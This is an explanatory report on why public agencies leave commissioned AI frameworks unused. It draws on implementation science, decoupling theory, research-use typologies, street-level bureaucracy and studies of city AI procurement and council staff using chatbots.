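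Surgical checklists in Ontario, Canada, illustrate why fidelity matters. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist has surgical teams pause at three points to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. A 2009 study of the checklist in eight hospitals found that deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. Hospitals reported 92% compliance for April to June 2010 and at least 98% in every later period.

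*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations in three-month periods before 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with 106,370 operations in three-month periods afterward.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

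After adjustment for differences between patients and procedures, neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths includes a fall of up to about 20%, so the checklist may have saved some lives, but the interval excludes anything close to the near-halving in the original study.

Perhaps Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without really doing the checks. A coordinator inside each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, judged whether the team had completed the checklist, and the province did not require formal team training. Observers elsewhere have seen teams follow the checklist much less closely than Ontario's hospitals reported. In a report published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024), teams performed at least 80% of the items in only about half of the operations observed, and their performance was related to surgeons' support.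 In one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed a mandatory checklist for 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed.

But the checklist itself may do less than the early studies suggested. Urbach and colleagues argued this in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to critics who mostly blamed poor implementation. Many of the checks had been standard practice for years. Teams are also most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are at the highest risk of dying, so patients with completed checklists would tend to do better even if the checklist had no effect. This probably explains much of the Dutch result.

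South Carolina put more work into implementation. Fourteen hospitals completed a voluntary twelve-step programme in which they adapted the checklist, tested it on a small scale and coached their teams. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths* describes researchers' comparison of these hospitals with the rest in the state. The drop in deaths is only weak evidence that implementation matters, because hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may have been improving anyway.

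Ontario's figures are not enough to settle the argument because nobody measured fidelity across the province. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem. If every agency reports completing its impact assessments but the number of harmful systems does not fall, the regulator will not know whether staff were careless or the assessment was useless. It is also unclear whether careful use was sustained in Ontario. Almost all of the province's large community hospitals still reported compliance of 99% or 100% in the first half of 2013, but this shows only that the reporting continued.

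### What separated good sites from bad in the veterans' health agency

Researchers used a weight-management programme called MOVE! to study which determinants distinguish successful sites from unsuccessful ones. A central office of the US Veterans Health Administration designed the programme and its guides, sent them to 155 medical centres, and left local staff to run it. Agencies receive AI frameworks in much the same way. In the second year, many facilities had no participants, while the most successful had 37 for every 1,000 eligible veterans.

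Damschroder and Lowery (2013), in *Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program*, studied five sites: two where implementation had gone well, two where it had gone badly, and one that was trying again after a failed start. The team interviewed 24 staff and rated 31 CFIR determinants at each site, from −2 (clear hindrance) to +2 (clear help). Ten determinants strongly distinguished the two successful sites from the two unsuccessful ones, two did so weakly, and most of the rest showed no consistent pattern.

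| Determinant | Low site A | Low site B | High site A | High site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working relationships and communication | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Leadership engagement | −2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Priority compared with other work | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Advantage over the alternatives | −2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Available resources | −2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Quality of the materials | −2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
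| Appointed local coordinator | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The first four rows list four of the ten strong determinants. The other six were planning, goals and feedback, regular review of progress, attention to patients' needs, dissatisfaction with existing services, and a climate in which staff felt safe to experiment.

Low site B is the most instructive for anyone commissioning a framework. It had excellent materials, a capable coordinator and an active physician champion, yet it reached only 3.4 veterans per 1,000 in the second year. MOVE! classes competed for rooms with classes on blood pressure and cholesterol, which counted towards the hospital's performance targets, while MOVE! had no target. The coordinator bought supplies with her own money until managers approved some funding.

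Available resources only weakly distinguished sites with high uptake from those with low uptake, because every site was short of staff time or space. This is modest evidence that lack of capacity doesn't fully explain low uptake. The sites with high uptake treated shortages as problems they could solve, and their leaders helped, in one case by agreeing to hire two people. A site's resources may therefore depend partly on its leaders' support.

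The study also shows that simple participant counts can mislead. In the first year, low site A recorded 26.7 participants per 1,000, almost the same as the better high site's 27.6. But site A's staff only carried out an initial assessment and then referred veterans to a community programme, with no follow-up.

Ten determinants out of 31 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only two sites in each group, chance alone would put both high sites above both low ones on up to one determinant in six, or about five of the 31. The analysts also sometimes knew how well a site had done when they rated it. Staff gave interviews after the programme had succeeded or failed, and those at a struggling site may describe their leaders more harshly. The findings on leadership, communication and priority are plausible, but a study of five sites cannot establish that these factors caused the difference.

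### A hypothetical benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency receives a 60-page AI assessment from its parent ministry. The agency has 20 automated systems. One of them, a model that selects claims for fraud checks, will launch in six weeks. Each assessment takes three people two days.

The framework first falls short on relative advantage and fit with existing work. The fraud team has just completed a data protection assessment, many of the framework's questions look the same, and nobody can explain what it adds. In Normalization Process Theory, this is a lack of coherence.

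The next problem is leadership and priority. The director forwards the assessment with a supportive note but asks about the claims backlog at every weekly meeting and never about the assessment. Staff correctly conclude that the agency does not really expect them to do it, so the implementation climate is poor even though no one has criticized the framework.

The team then runs out of time. Assessing all 20 systems would take one person 120 working days, more than half a year, and the director has not released anyone from other duties. Caseworkers, as street-level bureaucrats, may decide what happens to a claim once the model has flagged it, but none takes part in the assessment, so the team has to guess at the answers about human oversight.

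Two weeks after the launch, a junior analyst fills in the form by copying from the data protection assessment. The ministry records the form as received but sends no comments. The analyst changes jobs, and nobody starts on the other 19 systems. The agency has adopted the framework, but penetration is one system in 20, fidelity is poor and sustainability is zero.

Cutting the assessment to ten pages would save time, but it would not give the team a reason to do it or make anyone read the answers. The agency would probably gain more if the director required a completed assessment before approving the launch and freed three people for two days to do it. Even then, the team might treat the assessment as one more hurdle unless someone showed them a problem their earlier checks had missed.

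### Objections and replies

Users often complain that CFIR is too long. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues received 134 completed surveys from researchers who had published work using the original version. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 58% thought it at least partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% considered it easy for non-researchers to use. That is a serious drawback for an official who has two weeks to work out why a framework is going unused. But more respondents wanted to add something (42%) than to remove something (28%), and the revised list is longer.

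The researchers reply that users can choose a subset of determinants, guided by experts, earlier studies or theory, while staying alert for others. This is sensible, but it brings back much of the judgement that a comprehensive list was meant to limit, and a manager who asks only about staffing will probably conclude that staffing is a problem.

A more damaging objection is that these models explain outcomes better than they predict them. *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework* (Kirk, Kelley and colleagues, 2016) found 26 studies that made meaningful use of CFIR, 15 of which applied it after implementation. A researcher who already knows the outcome can explain almost anything by choosing from dozens of determinants. Measurement is also weak. Weiner noted in 2009 that most publicly available instruments for measuring readiness had limited evidence of reliability or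 validity.

Three studies have tested Klein and Sorra's theory more rigorously. Klein and Knight report that implementation climate predicted the use of new software in a study that followed 39 manufacturing plants over time. *Implementing computer technology*, by Holahan, Aronson and colleagues, found strong support for the theory in 69 schools. *Innovation implementation effectiveness*, Sawang and Unsworth's study of 135 organisations, found that policies and practices were linked to effective implementation through climate.

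This is better evidence than five hospitals can provide, but there is little of it. By 2011 Weiner, Belden and colleagues had found only six empirical studies of climate, and three of the five quantitative ones had confused individual with organisational data in their statistical models. Causation may also run the other way, because staff who see colleagues using something may conclude that their organisation expects it.

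Critics also question whether models from health care apply elsewhere. Among the surveyed CFIR users, 83% had used it in health care and 8% in education. Two-thirds thought it suited different settings, but most of them had little experience of other settings. Klein and Sorra's work is a better reply, because they drew on research into workplace information technology and other researchers then tested their theory in factories and schools. Organisational determinants such as leadership and competing priorities therefore seem likely to matter in government agencies too, though their relative importance may differ.

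Implementation science assumes that whoever introduces a practice wants people to use it, and this is the assumption least likely to hold in government. Klein and Knight treat weak support from managers as an obstacle to overcome. But if leaders commissioned an AI framework mainly for appearance, training and shorter forms would not make them want agencies to use it.

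## Why organisations commission advice and do not use it

A government department can benefit from commissioning an AI framework even if nobody ever applies it. Asking a respected institute for advice makes the department harder to criticise, and this protection starts as soon as the department announces the project. If protection was the main aim, low uptake does not mean the rollout failed, because the department had already achieved that aim with the announcement.

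### Formal structures and legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) tries to explain why modern organisations have so many departments, job titles and written procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. It argues that organisations adopt whatever society regards as the proper way to run things because this wins them trust, money and a better chance of survival. This added to the usual explanation, that formal structure coordinates work. Meyer and Rowan called such shared beliefs "myths" because people accept them without checking whether the practice works, though the beliefs need not be false. They wrote that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", a purpose that an AI ethics framework can also serve.

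Accepted practices can conflict with the work an organisation actually does. General rules often suit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum is wrong for the pupils in a class. Accepted practices can also contradict one another, and some cost money without improving anything the organisation produces. Meyer and Rowan note that consultants who bring "external blessings" are hard to justify by productivity but may be very important for legitimacy.

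An organisation that rejects the practice loses trust, and one that enforces it disrupts its own work. It can avoid both through decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policy and daily work. The organisation keeps the policy, lets staff work as they see fit, and avoids close inspection because that would document the gap. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where output is hard to judge, as in schools and government bureaucracies. The harm that an AI review prevents is also very hard to judge.

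Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation may work informally to make things go well, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their article sets out propositions for others to test, so it gives a reason to look for decoupling in government agencies but is not evidence that decoupling caused an AI framework to go unused.

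### Policies that nobody carries out, and policies that miss their purpose

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that organisations facing growing demands for accountability increasingly do what their policies require, but that this does little to achieve the policies' goals. They called this means–ends decoupling. They argued that it was more common than policy–practice decoupling, where organisations do not follow their own policies, but that researchers had concentrated on the latter and overlooked it.

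The White House budget office wanted agencies to share what they learned from buying AI, but none of the four agencies that GAO examined was systematically collecting lessons. This gap between policy and practice may have been unintended. In Australia, agencies that repeated the official standard's wording in their AI statements did carry out the policy, but readers learned little about how those agencies used AI.

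Compliance figures cannot distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. Ontario's near-perfect figures for its surgical checklist, for example, fit the first if teams only ticked the boxes, and the second if teams did the checks but the checks added nothing.

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes how means–ends decoupling developed in an international development charity. People in donor countries wanted proof that the charity managed aid well, so its UK head office began counting "beneficiaries". Staff in the Asian office, who had been good at small pilot projects designed for particular places, started copying existing projects that raised the count and avoided advocacy because its beneficiaries were harder to count. They built more toilets, with hardly any evidence that local people became healthier.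 The director for Asian operations called it a success "in the books" and a failure to those who worked there. A ministry that judged agencies by how many impact assessments they completed could easily get the same result, with teams assessing a dozen simple systems and putting off the difficult one.

More monitoring may move an organisation from not carrying out a policy to carrying it out without achieving its goal, which is called means–ends decoupling. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) reviewed research on decoupling in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* and concluded that outside scrutiny makes organisations put more effort into their policies, but that they may still miss the goal. If the same holds for AI frameworks, a mandate with audits should raise the number of completed assessments more reliably than it improves systems. However, the two problems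 are not always easy to tell apart. One of the review's examples of means–ends decoupling is the UK police service, which adopted part-time working but gained only slightly more part-time posts. That could equally mean that managers never really carried out the policy.

Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complex, keep them in constant reform and divert resources from their core goals. American AI governance shows signs of the first two. It has 94 government-wide requirements, and two major White House memos were replaced within about a year of publication. But AI was changing quickly and a new president had taken office, which could explain both.

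### Advice as a signal

Martha Feldman and James March made a similar argument about information in their 1981 paper *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*. According to Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), they observed that people in organisations collect information without using it, request reports without reading them, and act before the information they requested arrives. Their main explanation was that gathering information is a sign of competence. Few people can judge whether a minister made the right decision about an algorithm, but anyone can see that the minister consulted experts, so commissioning advice signals competence whether or not the minister reads it.

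Feldman and March also gave reasons that have little to do with appearance. People can absorb only so much information. The people who gather it are often not the people who need it, and may care more about volume than relevance. Decision makers expect others to judge them with hindsight, so they ask for more than they can use. Organisations also collect information for surveillance, and most of it matters only when something goes wrong. This last reason is a fair defence of algorithm registers, because a register that nobody consults for three years may still be worth keeping if it later helps an auditor trace a faulty system.

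Commissioning advice can also let an official put off a decision while the experts are still writing. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) lists delay among the purposes of "symbolic" use, in which an organisation collects information with no real intention of taking it seriously.

Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it in name only. This is hard to test, because officials are unlikely to write such an expectation down. The argument covers only auditing and accounting practices that turn an organisation's work into numbers. Ramoglou and colleagues exclude ethical commitments, which they think organisations should honour. Many AI frameworks contain both, so the argument might apply to a framework's scoring sheet but not to its principle of fairness.

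### What counts as using advice

Advice can also go unused when everyone involved is sincere. Caplan (1979) described researchers and policymakers as two communities with different languages, values and rewards. Researchers tend to add complexity and resist firm conclusions, while officials need a workable answer to a particular problem. A university can therefore write an excellent framework that doesn't help a procurement official who has to sign a contract within days. The National Research Council accepts that the contrast is partly true but notes that it produces a long list of faults on both sides, with little guidance on which matter most.

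Commissioned frameworks also involve a third group, the project teams who are supposed to use them. A National Academies literature review lists a specific request from the decision maker as one of the conditions that favour the use of research. An AI framework meets that condition for the central official who ordered it, but not for the project teams who receive it.

AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises a 1979 article in which Carol Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government, distinguished seven meanings of "use". The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

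| Weiss's meaning | What it might look like for an AI framework |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven: a discovery leads to an application | Researchers invent a test for bias and agencies take it up |
| Problem-solving: research helps officials choose how to reach an agreed goal | A team uses an assessment to decide whether to launch |
| Interactive: researchers are one voice among many | Researchers, lawyers and suppliers work out a safeguard together |
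| Political: people use research to support a position they already hold | An opponent of a system cites the framework against it |
| Tactical: having the research serves some other purpose | A minister answers criticism by pointing to the commission |
| Enlightenment: ideas slowly change how people think | Buyers who never read the framework start asking about error rates |
| Intellectual enterprise: research and policy follow the same fashions | Ministries and institutes all take up "trustworthy AI" |

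Problem-solving use is the closest to uptake and is what most commissioners say they want. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect this from commissioned research. Officials would need a well-defined decision, the authority to make it, and a question that information could help settle. The findings would then have to be clear, arrive while officials were still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests.

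A set of AI principles usually fails the first condition because it is meant to cover hundreds of future decisions that nobody has specified. An impact assessment is more likely to meet it, since a team can complete one for a specific system before that system launches.

Weiss thought slow enlightenment was the most common way for social research to influence policy. Carrie Conaway, whose career has focused on connecting research and policy, cites Weiss's 1977 observation that officials turn to research mainly to understand a problem and less often to find a solution. The idea of slow enlightenment is comforting to anyone whose framework sits unread, but it is hard to disprove. The case for it would be stronger if agencies that received a framework began writing new safety tests into their contracts while similar agencies without it did not.

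Bad ideas can spread in the same way, and Weiss warned that the result might be "endarkenment". An official who remembers only that AI needs human oversight may approve a system that gives a caseworker ten seconds to check each result.

### Telling appearance from lack of capacity

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency left a framework unused because its leaders wanted only the announcement or because it ran out of staff. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examines 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where companies left the response to local units without coordinating it, some responses were intentional and others emerged without a plan. A ministry with many semi-independent agencies could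 well produce the same mixture of intentional and unplanned responses.

The terms of the commission are better evidence, because officials set them before anyone knows what will happen to the framework. The two explanations suggest different patterns in those terms, although nobody seems to have tested these patterns on AI frameworks.

| What to look for | If leaders mainly wanted the appearance | If they wanted use but lacked capacity |
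|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money for writing and launching only | A request for implementation money, cut or refused |
| Named owner | Nobody, once the authors leave | Someone with too little time |
| Follow-up | No date | A date that slips |
| Offer of free help | Little interest | Uptake rises |
| Outside evaluation | Resistance | Cooperation, even if the result is embarrassing |

A missing budget is weak evidence that an agency commissioned a framework for appearance, since a poor agency may have no money even if it wants to use the framework. Naming an owner and setting a review date cost almost nothing, so the absence of either is stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of commissions made for appearance lack an implementation budget and 70% lack an owner, while 75% of sincere but underfunded commissions lack a budget and 20% lack an owner. An observer who initially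 thought the two explanations equally likely would put the chance that the commission was for appearance at about 55% after learning only that there was no budget, and at about 78% after learning only that there was no owner.

By this test, several governments look at least partly sincere. The US Department of Defense gave another body the job of coordinating its AI principles. The UK's digital unit revised its data ethics framework after finding that few people knew of it. But owners and review dates are also formal structures of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. Leaders who know what auditors look for can appoint an owner with no authority. A completed review and the changes an agency made afterwards are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the plan.

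Both explanations can be true at once. A minister may want protection from criticism while the official who drafts the contract wants a tool that works. Lack of capacity can reflect low priority, because leaders decide how staff spend their time, as in the veterans' weight-management programme.

### When leaving a framework unused is reasonable

An agency may be right not to use a framework, because a poor one can do harm if staff take it seriously. Ramoglou and colleagues point out that decoupling can protect an organisation from a damaging practice. The charity they describe would probably have served people better if it had reported its beneficiary numbers to head office and carried on with its pilot projects.

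A framework may also duplicate existing legal requirements. If a data protection assessment already covers the same risks and someone reads it, a second form adds work but little benefit. The framework may also not fit the agency's systems. For example, a team responsible for a fee calculator that applies a fixed formula can't sensibly answer questions about training data.

Selective use can be better than full compliance. If only three of the imaginary benefits agency's 20 automated systems could seriously affect claimants, assessing those three, at six working days each, would take 18 days instead of 120. An auditor would record a completion rate of 15%, but the agency would have examined the systems that mattered and could spend some of the time saved on testing them.

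An agency that chooses not to use a framework should be able to prove that it made that choice. It could record before launch why it was not using the framework and which other check covered the same risk. Without a record, an outsider cannot tell a sound refusal from neglect. Somebody else should review the reasons, because an agency that decides for itself whether a framework fits has an incentive to find that it doesn't. The Dutch auditors saw the same incentive in how organisations classify the risk of their own AI systems.

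Organisations can also end up carrying out policies they first adopted symbolically. Jabbouri and colleagues describe organisations that felt compelled to do so after they came under closer monitoring. Staff may also carry out a policy because they do not realise it is only for show. Ramoglou and colleagues regard this as an accident that policymakers should prevent, but it could be welcome if the policy is a useful AI safeguard.

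Critics can also help get unused advice applied. The National Research Council argues that when policymakers cite evidence, even just to justify themselves, their opponents find it harder to ignore, and evidence gradually gains a larger place in the debate. Similarly, after an algorithm fails, a member of parliament could ask why the ministry never applied its own framework. Pressure from parliament preceded much of the growth in the Dutch algorithm register, though more entries do not prove that any system became safer. It is also unclear how often symbolic policies are eventually put into practice, because those that never are attract less attention.

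## How officials handle frameworks in daily work

Even when leaders want their agencies to use a framework, officials have to fit it into an already full working day. The five main studies of officials' daily work with AI each draw on 16 to 27 interviews, so they are much better evidence of how things happen than of how often.

### How routines become policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky tried to explain why public services so often act against their own rules. He starts with demand. Many public services are free, so price doesn't limit demand, and improving a service tends to attract more people. People who need a welfare office usually can't go elsewhere, so the office keeps its clients even when it treats them badly. Staff nearly always have more cases than they can handle properly.

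The rules they work under also conflict. A caseworker is supposed to treat everyone equally but also respond to each person's circumstances, and to be both thorough and quick. Lipsky contrasts the caseworker with a drill sergeant, who can make soldiers march in step without knowing anything about them. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1998), a reprint of an earlier essay, adds that people regularly challenge these officials' authority.

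Officials cope by rationing and simplifying. They make people wait, volunteer less information, sort people into familiar types and concentrate on the cases they think they can help. They can do this without bad intentions, but claimants experience these routines rather than the law as written. Lipsky concludes that the routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He still thinks reform is possible, since managers have found ways to bring front-line work closer to an agency's goals.

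### A form added to a full caseload

Suppose a caseworker at the imaginary benefits agency works 35 hours a week and decides 35 claims, one an hour. The ministry then requires a form for every claim the fraud model flags, explaining how the caseworker checked the model's output. If the model flags ten claims a week and each form takes 15 minutes, the forms take two and a half hours. A caseworker who completes every form properly decides two or three fewer claims a week, or more than 100 fewer a year. One who pastes the same paragraph into every form spends perhaps 20 minutes a week on them and decides almost as many claims as before.

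The manager can see the backlog that the careful caseworker creates, but can't easily see that the other caseworker's forms are worthless. If most of the office pastes, the agency is in practice accepting the model's output and attaching a paragraph. Caseworkers might also write careful forms for the claims most likely to be appealed and paste the rest, a fairly sensible way to ration their time. The ministry would record 100% completion whichever they did. Rewarding careful forms would improve the implementation climate, but caseworkers would still be two and a half hours short unless managers also accepted fewer decisions.

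*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes similar behaviour during the trial of an AI tool in an American social services agency. A frontline worker said that colleagues were running the tool without critically assessing its output. The worker thought they may have lacked time, but may also have feared insulting the developers or not known what feedback the developers wanted, so a lighter caseload alone might not have helped. This is one person's account of other people's motives, but the trial it describes would have looked successful to anyone who only counted how often staff ran the tool.

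### Who the street level is now

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were moving discretion away from caseworkers. When software calculates a student grant or issues a traffic fine, no official weighs the individual case, and the people who turn the law into code make the important choices. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) describes the same shift towards developers and warns that it can exclude people without technical knowledge from important decisions.

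Caseworkers keep their discretion where a system only advises them. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people in late 2016, mostly public servants and contractors who built or managed machine learning systems in five countries. A modeller in a justice ministry said that staff might use a model's output only when it agreed with their intuition. The former head of a national predictive policing strategy recalled that helicopter pilots resented directions from a model, while motorcycle officers were happy to follow a list of high-risk areas because they had joined to catch criminals. Officials' willingness to defer to software therefore seems to depend partly on whether they like the work it directs them to do.

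Data scientists have a different kind of discretion. *Paper vs. practice* (Fest, Wieringa and Wagner, 2022) studied people who work with data in 25 Dutch municipalities and the national police, using 24 interviews (21 with police staff) and 97 field notes (94 from municipalities). Staff had a lot of freedom to decide how accurate a system needed to be. One police employee said data scientists "just kind of make up" such standards. In one municipality, colleagues joked about the "Lisa standard", named after their supervisor, by which a system was good enough if she understood it and agreed.

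Choices like these can affect more people than any single caseworker does. If a fraud model screens 100,000 honest claimants, accepting a false alarm rate of 2% instead of 1% wrongly flags another 1,000 of them. A caseworker who sees a rule harming a client can sometimes bend it, but a data scientist may never meet anyone affected by the model's threshold.

Buyers decide which system an agency gets and what its supplier must disclose. In Dutch municipalities, privacy officers often decide what the legal and ethical rules mean for a project, because few others know the frameworks well. This division of labour can lead staff to leave legal checks to someone else. A police data professional told Fest and colleagues that he didn't really bother with legislation and assumed that whoever wanted his techniques had already checked that they were lawful.

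Specialists don't always like the paperwork either. A municipal data protection officer described giving up on a questionnaire for data protection assessments after an hour, with much of it still to do, and telling colleagues "it's great, but I won't use it". A busy project team whose main job isn't data protection is unlikely to finish it either.

Only the caseworkers are street-level bureaucrats in the strict sense, because data scientists, buyers and privacy officers seldom deal directly with people or cases. But Lipsky studied caseworkers because their choices become the policy in effect, and the same is true of the other groups' choices. A commissioner who sends one form to one of these groups will probably miss decisions that the others make. Which groups make these decisions may also change as organisations hire new kinds of staff. *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through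 AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making*, based on 30 interviews in one large public institution, describes tensions among operational managers, organisation-wide analysts and "hybrid" in-house analysts, whose influence is growing.

### Whose objections count

Kawakami and colleagues contacted 19 American agencies that had used or considered AI in human services. Four replied and three took part. Of the 16 people interviewed, six were agency leaders, six were researchers or developers, two led frontline teams and two were frontline workers.

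Leaders and developers mostly attributed frontline objections to ignorance of the technology or fear of losing jobs, and tried to "convince" staff of its value. The workers' concerns were more practical. They were tired of hearing that using a tool only meant pushing a button, when a model needed someone to enter the data consistently. They also expected lawyers to cite favourable risk scores in court to argue for returning children to homes that caseworkers considered unsafe. Developers usually consulted frontline workers only after choosing what the model should predict.

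At one agency, a researcher pointed out how much data entry a new tool would require, and colleagues suggested software to fill in some fields automatically. The development team couldn't build it because another group controlled the data system. An impact assessment might well have recorded this problem accurately without giving anyone the power to fix it.

Power also affected which ethical objections stopped a project. A director who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent blocked a tool for scoring the risk of child maltreatment after wondering how it would have treated her own family. The development team's manager thought she was mistaken, because the tool would have rated her family as low risk. In the same study, a research worker had argued for years that agencies design AI around their own targets rather than the needs of the people they serve, and reported that colleagues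 were "tired of me saying" it. Nobody in either account mentioned a framework. A framework could have made the director explain her reasons, and it could have helped the research worker if it had given junior employees' objections some formal weight.

A city official in the same study called many AI guidelines "very aspirational" because they require jobs that cities don't have, such as an algorithm auditor, who would check AI tools against standards that also did not exist yet. But participants also said the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, had shaped what they checked before deploying a tool. An agency can evidently use parts of a framework that it cannot implement in full.

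Some agency lawyers advised staff not to build new AI tools for decisions, because the tools would produce information that opponents could use in a lawsuit. The same concern could discourage honest impact assessments, since a written list of possible harms would help anyone suing the agency. One leader avoided the lawyers altogether, complaining that they considered only the risks, not the benefits to families.

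### Buying AI without a review

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so their main chance to influence a system was when they bought it.

In a formal purchase, a city publishes a description of what it needs, suppliers submit proposals, a panel scores them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. Officials worried about an AI system can add questions to the published request, criteria to the scoring sheet or clauses to the contract. Some cities have done this with templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. But these changes don't affect tools that a city acquires without a formal purchase.

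| Route | Why the usual checks may not happen |
|---|---|
| Purchasing card or free account | The price is below the threshold for a formal purchase, and the employee accepts the supplier's standard terms |
| Donation | The city pays nothing, so purchasing staff may never hear of it |
| "Piggyback" contract | The city joins another government's contract, often without renegotiating it |
| Software update | The supplier adds AI to a product the city already uses |

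Cities set spending thresholds so that staff can concentrate on the riskiest purchases. Price is a poor guide to risk for AI, though it is a reasonable one for many goods. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier. City employees could follow every purchasing rule and still miss the safeguards that AI frameworks recommend.

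Johnson and colleagues compared what employees told them with cities' purchasing handbooks, so their evidence is stronger on how governments buy AI than on how often they use each purchasing route. They conclude that governments acquire most AI outside formal competitions. This may be true, but they did not count purchases, and 19 interviews can't establish a proportion.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free and cheap tools. One ran it inside a central online purchasing system that staff already had to use, and an IT analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI system. Few of the other cities were as centralised. The researchers found the seven cities through professional contacts, not at random, and 10 of the 19 interviewees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents. Small cities have fewer specialists, so they are probably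 less likely to have such a review. Even in a random sample, three out of seven would be compatible with anything from about 10% to 80% of all cities having one.

A review also needs someone with the authority to reject a purchase. In one city with a compulsory review, an IT leader refused to buy a product after the supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

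Suppliers can prevent an agency from using a framework even when its staff are willing. Several refused to complete the coalition's factsheet, which asks about training data and test results. A city official told Kawakami and colleagues about a tool for assessing road conditions that seemed to direct investment towards wealthy neighbourhoods. A council member spotted the pattern, but the supplier would not explain it. Staff completing an impact assessment for that tool would have had to guess the most important answer or leave it blank.

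Even officials who knew which questions to ask could not always judge the answers. A privacy manager in one city could ask suppliers for a measure of how well a model fitted its data, but her department did not know what score was good enough. Frameworks often let agencies set such thresholds because their circumstances differ. This is defensible, but it leaves a difficult technical judgement to staff who are poorly equipped to make it.

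### Chatbots that nobody approved

Staff can also start using AI without buying anything. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other specialists in the UK between June and August 2025, focusing on local councils and services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Several said that council staff were using ChatGPT secretly or unsafely, sometimes pasting in confidential case notes. One participant said council traffic to ChatGPT had grown by more than a thousand users a month.

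In 2024 the national government told civil servants never to enter sensitive information or personal data into such tools, and it later published longer guidance for the public sector. Council workers are not civil servants, so some may not have realised that the rule or the guidance concerned them. Local policies were not much easier to use. One participant described a council's policy as "long winded", full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

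This fits Lipsky's account of coping. A practitioner with too many reports to write finds a tool that shortens the job, and a colleague copies the method. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, also observes that overburdened government workers have understandable reasons to use new technology. Participants in the UK study thought cautious managers made matters worse, because staff without a safe official tool turned to public ones. A ban can reduce official use but leave managers knowing less about what people are doing.

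The researchers did not observe secret use, which weakens the evidence for it. Participants mostly described what other people did, and traffic figures do not show what anyone typed. "Secret" use may also not break any rules. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, which represents councils, in which only 3% of responding councils had completely banned generative AI on their devices. In many councils, staff could open a public chatbot without breaking the rules but would break them by entering personal data.

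Surveys suggest that the problem extends well beyond a few British councils. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's local government law blog Coates' Canons, cites a survey of American public sector workers in which 72% used AI at work but only 32% of those users had access to an enterprise-grade tool, which suggests that about half of all respondents used AI at work without one. More than a third were unsure whether their organisation had a formal AI policy. In a separate 2025 survey of employees generally, 48% admitted uploading sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. The post gives few details of either sample, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

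Officials still need to check the output of approved tools. A participant in the UK study described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary's meaning was completely different. If the social worker had not read the summary, the child or adult concerned might have received the wrong care plan. This check depended on the social worker having enough time to read the summary, which is less likely with a heavy caseload.

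A few practical measures might reduce unsafe use. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, requires staff to send even free AI services through its normal software approval process. Coates' Canons also recommends asking employees whether they can understand and apply the policy, because they cannot tell from a label such as "high risk" what they may do. Approval has to be quick, because if it takes three months and a report is due on Friday, staff will probably keep using the public chatbot.

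### Resistance, or ethics without the paperwork

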